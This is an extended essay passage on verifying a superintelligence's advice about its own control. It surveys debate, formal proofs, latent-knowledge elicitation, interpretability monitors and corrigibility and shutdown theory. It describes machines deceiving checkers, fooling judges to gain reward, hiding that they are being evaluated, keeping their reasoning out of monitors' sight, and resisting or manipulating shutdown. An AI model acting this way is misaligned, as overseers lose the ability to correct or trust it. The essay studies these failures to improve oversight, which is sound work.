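Passing can even count against a machine. A docile machine's honest answer may be awkward and incomplete, while a hostile machine can write its answer to suit the people checking it. If docile machines pass 60% of the time and hostile ones 95%, a pass lowers the chance that the machine is docile from 70% to about 60%.

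People who start out certain cannot learn anything from the checks. Barrat says that Good, an atheist, raised his probability that God exists from zero to a small positive number late in life, because at zero not even God's appearance could have changed his mind. Likewise, no check could change the mind of someone who is certain that every superintelligence is hostile, or that this one is docile.

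Even a docile machine may be wrong about how to control it. Suppose that a docile machine's advice works four times in five when it passes people's checks, and that a hostile machine's advice never works. If there is a 95% chance that the machine is docile, the chance that people have found a method of control is only about 76%.

### An expert without peers

People face a similar problem with human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, as a juror may have to. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert "blind", and Goldman wanted to show that it need not be. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are less helpful when the expert is a machine with no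 human peer.

A novice often cannot judge the premises of two disagreeing experts, but may notice that one answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as some evidence of greater expertise. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A superintelligence would presumably beat any human opponent whether or not it was right, so its victory would be no evidence of its honesty. A debate against an equally able machine might be more informative.

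Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis, H. Goldman shows that their two opinions together count in favor of H by a factor of

If X and Y both believe H, the strength of their shared belief as evidence for H is [P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H is false)]. The first ratio compares how likely X is to believe H when H is true and when it is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y, given that X believes H.

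The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y believes whatever X believes, as a guru's disciple might, the second fraction is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, whether H is true or false.

Agreement among a thousand copies of a machine, like agreement among a thousand disciples, may rule out a random slip, but not a fault or motive that they all share. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI agents' findings will be more closely correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents share training data and much else. They describe ten papers that each seem to show the next AI is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same doubtful theory of how AI agents behave, the danger is much greater than the number of papers suggests. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle about independence is true in general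 and says that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, asking more copies of a hostile machine is pointless if they would all back the same lie.

Novices also rely on degrees and licenses, through which experts vouch for one another. Human examiners could confirm that a superintelligence had reached their own level by testing it on what they know, but they could not vouch for it beyond that. Another machine could, but people would then need a reason to trust that machine. Levy makes the same objection to relying on experts to rate other experts.

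Interests are easier to discover, at least with people. Goldman cites research that found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows who paid for a study can discount its result. Nobody pays the machine, but it is advising on its own restraint, and if Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, almost any final goal would give it a reason to prefer weak restraints. The novice may have no disinterested adviser to turn to instead. The company that built the machine also has an interest, since it cannot sell a machine it admits it cannot control.

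Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that this person knows something, even without understanding how they know it. A superintelligence could build a superb record of this kind within months.

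But such a record is mainly evidence of competence, and people would be more worried about honesty. A hostile machine that wanted us to trust it on one question would have good reason to answer the others correctly. We also might not find out that its advice on control was wrong until a machine escaped. Levy points out that when new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if a machine behaves well for a year after engineers adopt its advice, it might have done so anyway.

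Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria let people extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but do not give them a reliable place to start. If he is right, people should start with machines whose work they can still judge for themselves. They would have a large advantage over jurors assessing an expert witness, because engineers can erase a machine's memory and ask it the same question a thousand times in different circumstances, including some in which a hostile machine would gain by lying. How much they would learn depends on whether the machine can tell these tests from cases where people will act on its answer.

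## Can people check advice from a machine cleverer than they are?

Sometimes they can, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each with three alternatives, and the task is to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. With 100 letters, there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, far too many to try. But if a machine offers a solution, a person can check it against the conditions by hand in an afternoon, even if the machine is hostile.

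If the puzzle has no solution, the machine has a harder job, because it has to prove that all 10³⁰ choices of letters fail instead of pointing to one that works. Advice about control includes claims like this. Engineers can inspect the design of a switch, but the claim that a superintelligence will never get around the switch covers everything a superintelligence might do. To rely on that claim, people would have to check a proof that they could not have found themselves.

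### Proofs from an untrusted source

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check them. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. To rely on the theorem, a person must trust this program and read the theorem's statement, but does not have to follow the proof or know who wrote it. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, a reader can check how one recent release translated its results into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

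In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. According to the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT must, in the worst case, take time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of letters and c is a fixed positive number. If c were 1/10, for example, every ten extra letters would double the work. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

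Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the new method's running time as about n multiplied by log log n/√(log n), ignoring a constant. That fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. Lance Fortnow, the complexity theorist who wrote the post, had not verified the proof, but two days after the announcement he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

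This is very close to what Good hoped for. A machine found something that people had not discovered in 27 years, and they could rely on the result without trusting the machine. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of another AI-generated proof, about the equations for fluid flow. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

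### Verified but not understood

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model found. The proof is in Lean, but the website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". So people could be sure that the theorem was true while understanding only some of the reasons. They caught up fairly quickly in this case. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that they intended to be simple, and Impagliazzo and Paturi were among those who agreed to study OpenAI's version.

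The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. They do not want speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own work, so each submission for 2027 must include a video in which an author explains the paper. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

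People might be able to rely on a method of control that they had verified but did not understand, since a proof is just as strong when nobody has an intuition for it. But the proof may no longer apply if engineers later give the machine ten times as much memory or connect it to a new kind of network. Engineers who don't know why the method worked cannot tell which changes are safe. They would have to ask the machine again, when it might no longer be docile.

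### A theorem about the world

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check what the statement is. This is manageable for 3-SAT because everything in the puzzle is already mathematical. It is harder for the claim "this machine will stay under control", which is about a computer in a building, the people who work there and everyone they might talk to.

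Suppose an adviser proves that whenever an operator presses a switch, the machine stops within a second. To state this in Lean, a proof checker, someone has to describe the switch, the operator and the machine mathematically. The description might omit that the machine can pay the operator not to press the switch. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the machine might run for years after it should have stopped.

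*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to this problem. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier produces a proof, or some other guarantee that people can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

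Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a reservoir. The specification might be that the water never rises above 40 meters. The world model would include the rivers, the gates and the heaviest rain thought possible. Where the engineers were unsure, it would overstate the danger, for instance by assuming that the gates open more slowly than they probably do. The verifier might then prove that the water stays below 40 meters in any weather within those limits. If that was too hard to prove, it might prove instead that the chance of a flood was below one in a million a year.

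Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% a decade once engineers understood the theory better. They also suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. That estimate is a little optimistic, because a car that failed once every million miles on average would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without failing. Even a much longer test would provide little assurance about a machine that behaved well only when it recognized that it was being tested.

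Writing the specification is a serious difficulty for this approach, because no gauge measures harm to people the way one measures the water level in a reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. This would protect against a mistake in one specification, but not against something that all of them left out.

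The world model may be even harder to build. It should cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. The reservoir system can only open and close gates, but a superintelligence that gives advice can affect anything its readers can affect, so its world model would have to include the readers. Overestimating the danger does not help much, because if the model allows for every way that a clever message might influence someone, the verifier will probably reject every message.

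If the machine wrote the world model, Lean could not check whether the model matched the world. A hostile machine could write one that was accurate about everything except the machine's own means of escape. The engineers would have to test the model by observation. That is easier than testing the machine, which might behave better when watched, as a river would not, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that the proof was supposed to remove.

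Guaranteed safety is therefore most promising for machines with narrow jobs and for parts of a larger system. Engineers might prove, for example, that the software in a data center gives a program only one channel to the outside, but they would still need another way to judge what came through it.

### Two debaters and a judge

In their 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that requires no formal definitions. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system. Proponents of debate hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one.

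Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a company's accounts, which have 1,048,576 entries. Alice says the entries add up to $5 million, and Bob says they don't. The judge has time to look up only one entry. Bob asks Alice for the total of each half. If the two figures don't add up to $5 million, the judge can see that Alice has contradicted herself. If they do, but $5 million is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong one and asks her to split it again. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single entry, which the judge looks up. The judge has done 20 additions instead of more than a million. If Alice was telling the truth, Bob never finds a wrong figure, so he loses.

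Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that, with the help of two perfect debaters, judges can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. On their own, judges can check an answer that comes with a short proof, such as a solution to 3-SAT.

A typical question of this kind is whether White can force a win within 50 moves in some game like chess. A complete proof would need to include White's reply to everything Black might do. If Black has 30 options on each turn, that could mean 30⁵⁰ lines of play, or about 10⁷⁴. Instead of listing them all, the debaters play one game. Alice, who claims that White can force a win, plays White, and Bob plays Black. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her claim is true. The judge needs to know the rules but doesn't need to play well.

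### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters are not perfect, and a dishonest one may be able to exploit this. Suppose Alice says that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning it has no factors except 1 and itself. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows she is wrong because a quick test shows that the number is not prime. But the test does not find the factors, and finding them might take longer than anyone can wait. He can tell the judge that at least one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, but he cannot say which. If he guesses, he will almost certainly challenge a true claim and lose the debate.

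Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Bob could win in this case by explaining the quick test, but he may have no such shortcut when the question is whether a machine will stay under control. Alice does not need to know where the flaw is, as long as Bob cannot find it.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different game, prover-estimator debate, to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, lays out her 1,000 steps. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. He can say 99.9% for every range, which means he expects about one of them to contain a factor, enough to ruin the argument. Alice then has to pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If she knows no better than Bob where the factors are, she has nothing to object to, so she no longer gains anything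 from making the argument too complicated for both of them.

The new game can be unfair to an honest prover. If all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true, Bob may still give each a probability of 99.9%, and she may be unable to convince the judge that he is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. A long mathematical proof is usually not stable, since one false step can invalidate it, but people can check it with Lean. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable.

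### What happens when people and models judge debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for rival statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers analyzed 507 human judgments across their experiments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

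Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement, and afterward 57.6% did. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is discouraging for Good's condition, which imagines one machine giving advice, but fairly encouraging for people who can consult two. But the judges had only two statements to choose from, so they would have been right half the time by guessing. Debate mostly corrected their false beliefs. The best result, 65.3%, came from groups of judges whose votes had different weights.

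AI judges did not benefit reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority adopted the right one. The opposite happened in diverse panels. If a false answer can be more persuasive than a true one, adding judges of the same sort may make errors more likely.

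*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of the five pairs of models tested, and no differently in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong ones. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

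In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge treated the critic's points as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But if the pattern holds, a superintelligent critic would easily be better than the judge, yet might make verification harder, because the judge can verify fewer of the critic's points the further ahead the critic is. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and others, in which debate did better than three other oversight games between equally mismatched players, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

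### Training a model by debate

Nobody trained the models to debate in those experiments, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not learn during training and was not given the right answers. The researchers had the answers, so they could tell when the model was fooling the judge.

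Without a critic, the model first got better at mathematics and then better at fooling the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. The two-point difference matters less than the fact that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, because someone who did not know the right answers could not tell when to stop training.

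The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favored long answers. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short critique sometimes cannot explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead to this kind of cheating unless designers restrict the players. The fix was easy because they could see that the judge favored length, but a superintelligence might find a weakness in human judges that no human knows about.

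Debate also depends on both sides trying to win, a weakness that a game on mathematics problems cannot reveal. Two copies of a hostile machine might back the same lie about how to control them. Rewards for winning give each copy a reason not to do this during training, but a machine that cares more about escaping than about its next reward could do it anyway.

### The diamond in the vault

Even an honest critic is useful only if it says what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, asks how people could make sure that a machine tells them what it knows. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The system controls the doors and other machinery, and it can predict what will happen in the vault far better than its owners can. The owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front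 of the camera. The system's internal model of the vault includes the theft, but the owners still see a diamond.

The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They train part of it, the reporter, to answer questions, and they reward answers that match their own judgment. The reporter could do well either by putting the system's information into words or by predicting what the owners would believe after watching the footage and saying that.

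Suppose the owners judge 10,000 scenes and a picture fools them in 10. A reporter that tells the truth agrees with them 9,990 times, while one that says what they would believe agrees with them every time. Training therefore favors the second, even though nobody meant to reward it. If the owners find and correct their 10 mistakes, both reporters score the same, and training still doesn't favor the truthful one. The owners can install more cameras, but the dangerous cases are then those in which something fools every camera.

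Telling the truth might be easier for a machine to learn than predicting what people believe, because the system already represents the diamond, and predicting beliefs also requires a model of people. But a system that has learned from human writing already has such a model. And if it understands the vault very differently from us, as we understand disease very differently from an ant, translating that understanding may be the harder task. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training methods and could imagine a way for each to fail. They were looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so their failure to find one does not mean that ordinary training will produce the wrong reporter.

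The example applies to Good's condition if we replace the diamond with the question of whether a method of control will work. Like the machine that learned from the judges in Yudkowsky's essay contest, an adviser trained in this way might reassure people even if it had no goal of escaping.

### Students who surpass their teachers

A more hopeful possibility is that a strong model will learn what its weak teachers meant and ignore their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People cannot yet supervise a superintelligence, so the researchers had a small model stand in for people and a large model for the superintelligence. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and compared it with a large model trained on the right answers.

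They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the score of the large model when it is trained on the right answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the teacher's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

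The students usually did better than their teachers. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks when it had a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier model, and an extra reward for sticking to answers it was confident about. The results were much poorer for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

The result is encouraging because GPT-4 could already do the tasks and needed only a hint about which task was wanted. It is less encouraging for cases where the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. A student can learn to imitate a consistent error, such as always mistaking a picture in front of a camera for the real scene, more easily than it can learn to imitate random slips. Burns and colleagues recognized that future models might be very good at imitating human errors.

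In a later experiment on the same problem by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve only 66.7% of the test problems itself, but the model it trained without a critic reached 72.6%. By Burns's measure, this student recovered about 56% of the gap between the judge and the model trained on right answers, while the debate version recovered about 76%. But the student trained without a critic then learned the judge's mistakes and lost part of its gain. So a student can surpass a weak teacher and then, with more of the same training, learn to exploit it. Whether a series of slightly stronger teachers would avoid this is a separate question.

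### Reading the machine instead of asking it

Asking a machine questions may reward it for reassuring us, so people could look inside it instead. While a language model runs, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn activations into text. The method uses two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original.

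No person grades the descriptions, so the method avoids the problem in the vault example, where training rewards the reporter for matching human beliefs. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly reward truth either. The two copies could, in principle, come to use a word in a way that both decode correctly but people misread, so the researchers compared the descriptions with the results of other methods.

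They used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. People testing an adviser need to know when it believes this, and a tool that exposes the belief makes the test harder for a hostile machine to pass.

Simpler tools detect one behavior at a time. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports that models have a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a reward, and that the company's detectors can pick it up as it happens. Engineers usually build such detectors from known examples of the behavior. They have plenty of examples of models cheating on tests but none of a superintelligence giving false advice about how to control it, and they might not recognize one if they saw it.

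Researchers once hoped to get much closer to a proof by taking a network apart, explaining what every piece did, and checking for themselves whether it contained a plan to deceive them. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that goal, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team had worked mainly on a complete account of how neural networks operate, which has proved difficult, and now puts more effort into research that could improve safety within about 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly.

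Tools that translate activations into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

These tools are becoming more important because reading a model's written reasoning, which is easier, is becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it, but more of the reasoning now goes unwritten and can be examined only with the newer tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for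 monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Engineers also have to decide what to do when a monitor warns that a model is planning to deceive someone. They could train the model until the warnings stop, but the warnings would stop either if the model no longer planned to deceive anyone or if it had learned to plan in a way the monitor could not read. To find out which, the engineers would need a second monitor that they had never used in training.

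## Could a machine be built that stays willing to be controlled?

People would have much less need to check a machine's advice or monitor its thoughts if they could count on it to accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this disposition its usual name. A corrigible machine lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. It would still do so after becoming able to refuse, which a machine that is merely docile today might not. Soares and colleagues also want it to repair its shutdown button if the button breaks, or at least to tell someone, and to build only machines that are also corrigible.

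A machine with almost any fixed goal is less likely to achieve it if people switch it off. This is instrumental convergence again, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Understanding its makers better would not remove the problem. The machine that calculates pi might know that its makers had wanted something else and still have a reason to stop them from correcting it.

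Engineers could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, because the machine would still gain by getting its way and would look for kinds of deception the penalties did not cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather have a machine that had no incentive to deceive anyone.

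### Paying a machine to stop

Suppose a machine expects to earn 100 points if it keeps running, and its designers offer it points for shutting down when someone presses a button. If they offer 50, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If they offer 150, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. At exactly 100, it has no reason to do either until its prospects change. If a lucky break then raises the value of running to 1,000, it will start keeping people away from the button.

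Soares and colleagues examine a payment that adjusts itself, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The machine takes an action, a. Someone then presses the button or does not, and the machine acts once more. If nobody presses the button, it gets its ordinary utility, U_N. If someone does, it gets a utility for shutting down properly, U_S, plus a payment of

f(a) = E[U_N, if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S, if someone presses, given a],

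where E means the expected value. The payment makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation, whatever the machine does first. The machine will therefore give up nothing to prevent or cause a press, and when someone presses the button, it shuts down.

Unfortunately, the machine will also give up nothing to make a shutdown go well. Suppose it is writing software to run the cranes on a building site, and a version that stops the cranes when someone presses the shutdown button would take an extra minute to write. The machine won't take that minute, because it is compensated for whatever it loses in a bad shutdown. If someone then presses the button, the machine stops but the cranes keep moving.

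The compensation for being shut down can also make the machine seek shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of not being shut down would be 10, and the compensation would give the machine 10 points after tails as well. Since 10 is more than 5, it builds the arm. A machine that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this problem, but they found the crane problem harder.

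### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague tried to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their machine tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what she values. It can act immediately, bypassing the switch; turn itself off; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

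Suppose the machine thinks an action is worth +10 to the person overseeing it with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine therefore leaves the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

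Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly at a rate of e, a good action goes ahead only 1 − e of the time and a bad one goes ahead e of the time. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the machine becomes 99% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e. It will now defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

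In both cases the threshold is the machine's own chance of being wrong, so when the stakes are equal, it defers only to people who are less likely to err than it is. This is a sensible rule for a trainee surgeon, but a superintelligence would know more than its overseer about practically everything, so it would usually have reason to overrule her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off, and our judgment might be as poor as a toddler's compared with a superintelligence's.

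The stakes are not always equal, though. If a bad action would lose 500 points instead of 10, a machine that was 99% confident would get 4.9 by acting and 9.9 − 14.9e by waiting, so it would defer to someone who was wrong up to a third of the time. The machine therefore keeps deferring longest when a mistake would be worst. But it has to estimate the stakes itself, and it may not predict that people would consider the result a disaster.

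Designers cannot solve the problem by keeping the machine very unsure of itself. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a machine that is too uncertain will ask for permission so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

### When it has nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. The machine in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone because it can learn about the person's values from her choice. But it could also learn about them by reading, watching her or asking her friends. Once it has learned everything it can, it will learn nothing more from her choice and will have no reason to let her choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide what to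 do.

Russell replies that a machine that has correctly learned what people want will act on it, so it does no harm by overruling their mistakes. The danger is a machine that is certain about what people want but wrong. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that designers should start the machine with beliefs broad enough that it never rules out the preferences people actually have.

That protects against a machine that jumps to conclusions, but not against one that is learning about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and which is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist people who tried to switch it off to avoid being drugged, because by its measure they would be less satisfied without the drugs. More evidence would not correct it, because the mistake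 is in how its designers told it to use evidence. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI agent that is already trying to maximize a person's utility, and nobody has a reliable way to build one.

Even if Russell is right, his machine is aligned rather than controlled, because the person keeps her off switch only while the machine agrees she should have it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that she can lose it even when she is perfectly rational and the machine wants exactly what she wants. Suppose the machine's sensors show that a strange-looking repair will save a dam. An engineer who cannot see the readings would reasonably stop the repair, so the machine serves her better by not giving her the chance. It could show her the readings, but a superintelligence might have reasons that no human could follow.

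### Not caring how long it runs

In *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about why the problem is hard. The first is that, under some mild-looking conditions, a machine that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, while a machine that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

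Suppose a machine earns one point a day, and someone will switch it off tomorrow unless it interferes. If it values each day 99% as much as the day before, everything it would earn from tomorrow on is worth 99 points to it today, so it would sacrifice up to 99 points to keep running. If it values each day only half as much as the day before, it would give up at most one point. The impatient machine is much easier to shut down, but nobody would want it to run a ten-year research project.

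The theorems about when a machine will lack a preference between shutdown and survival assume that its preferences are complete. This means, roughly, that if it has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one of them will create a preference. People's preferences are not always like this. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. This person prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but may still have no preference between mint with chips and pistachio.

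Thornley proposes training machines to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, however good or bad either is. Among runs of the same length, they would still prefer better results to worse ones. Having no preference, in Thornley's sense, means choosing at random. Together with some other conditions, this makes a machine neutral, meaning it will not give up anything to change when people shut it down. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person might work very hard but would never pay for a seat belt. A machine could be neutral even if its other aims were terrible. One that wanted only paperclips would make as many as it could in whatever time it had, but would not fight for more time.

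An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it started with. The ice cream eater, for example, might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. A machine that foresaw this might decide to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan that avoids the bad trade and stick to it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that machines of this kind would do their jobs badly. If a machine can collect one coin in a short run or a thousand in a long run, it should choose the long run, but Thornley's training teaches it to choose the short one half the time. This is a real drawback, though Thornley argues that such machines could still be useful in the ordinary world, where they can rarely choose how long they will run. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that,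 because the machine ignores how likely each length is, it may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, and so may not behave as a machine that expects to be shut down should.

### Testing neutrality

Thornley and others first tried the training method on very simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues extended it to four small language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*. The models chose how long they would run before being shut down and how well they would do a task. The researchers reduced a model's reward if it kept choosing the same length of time, so it learned to vary the length while still choosing the better work.

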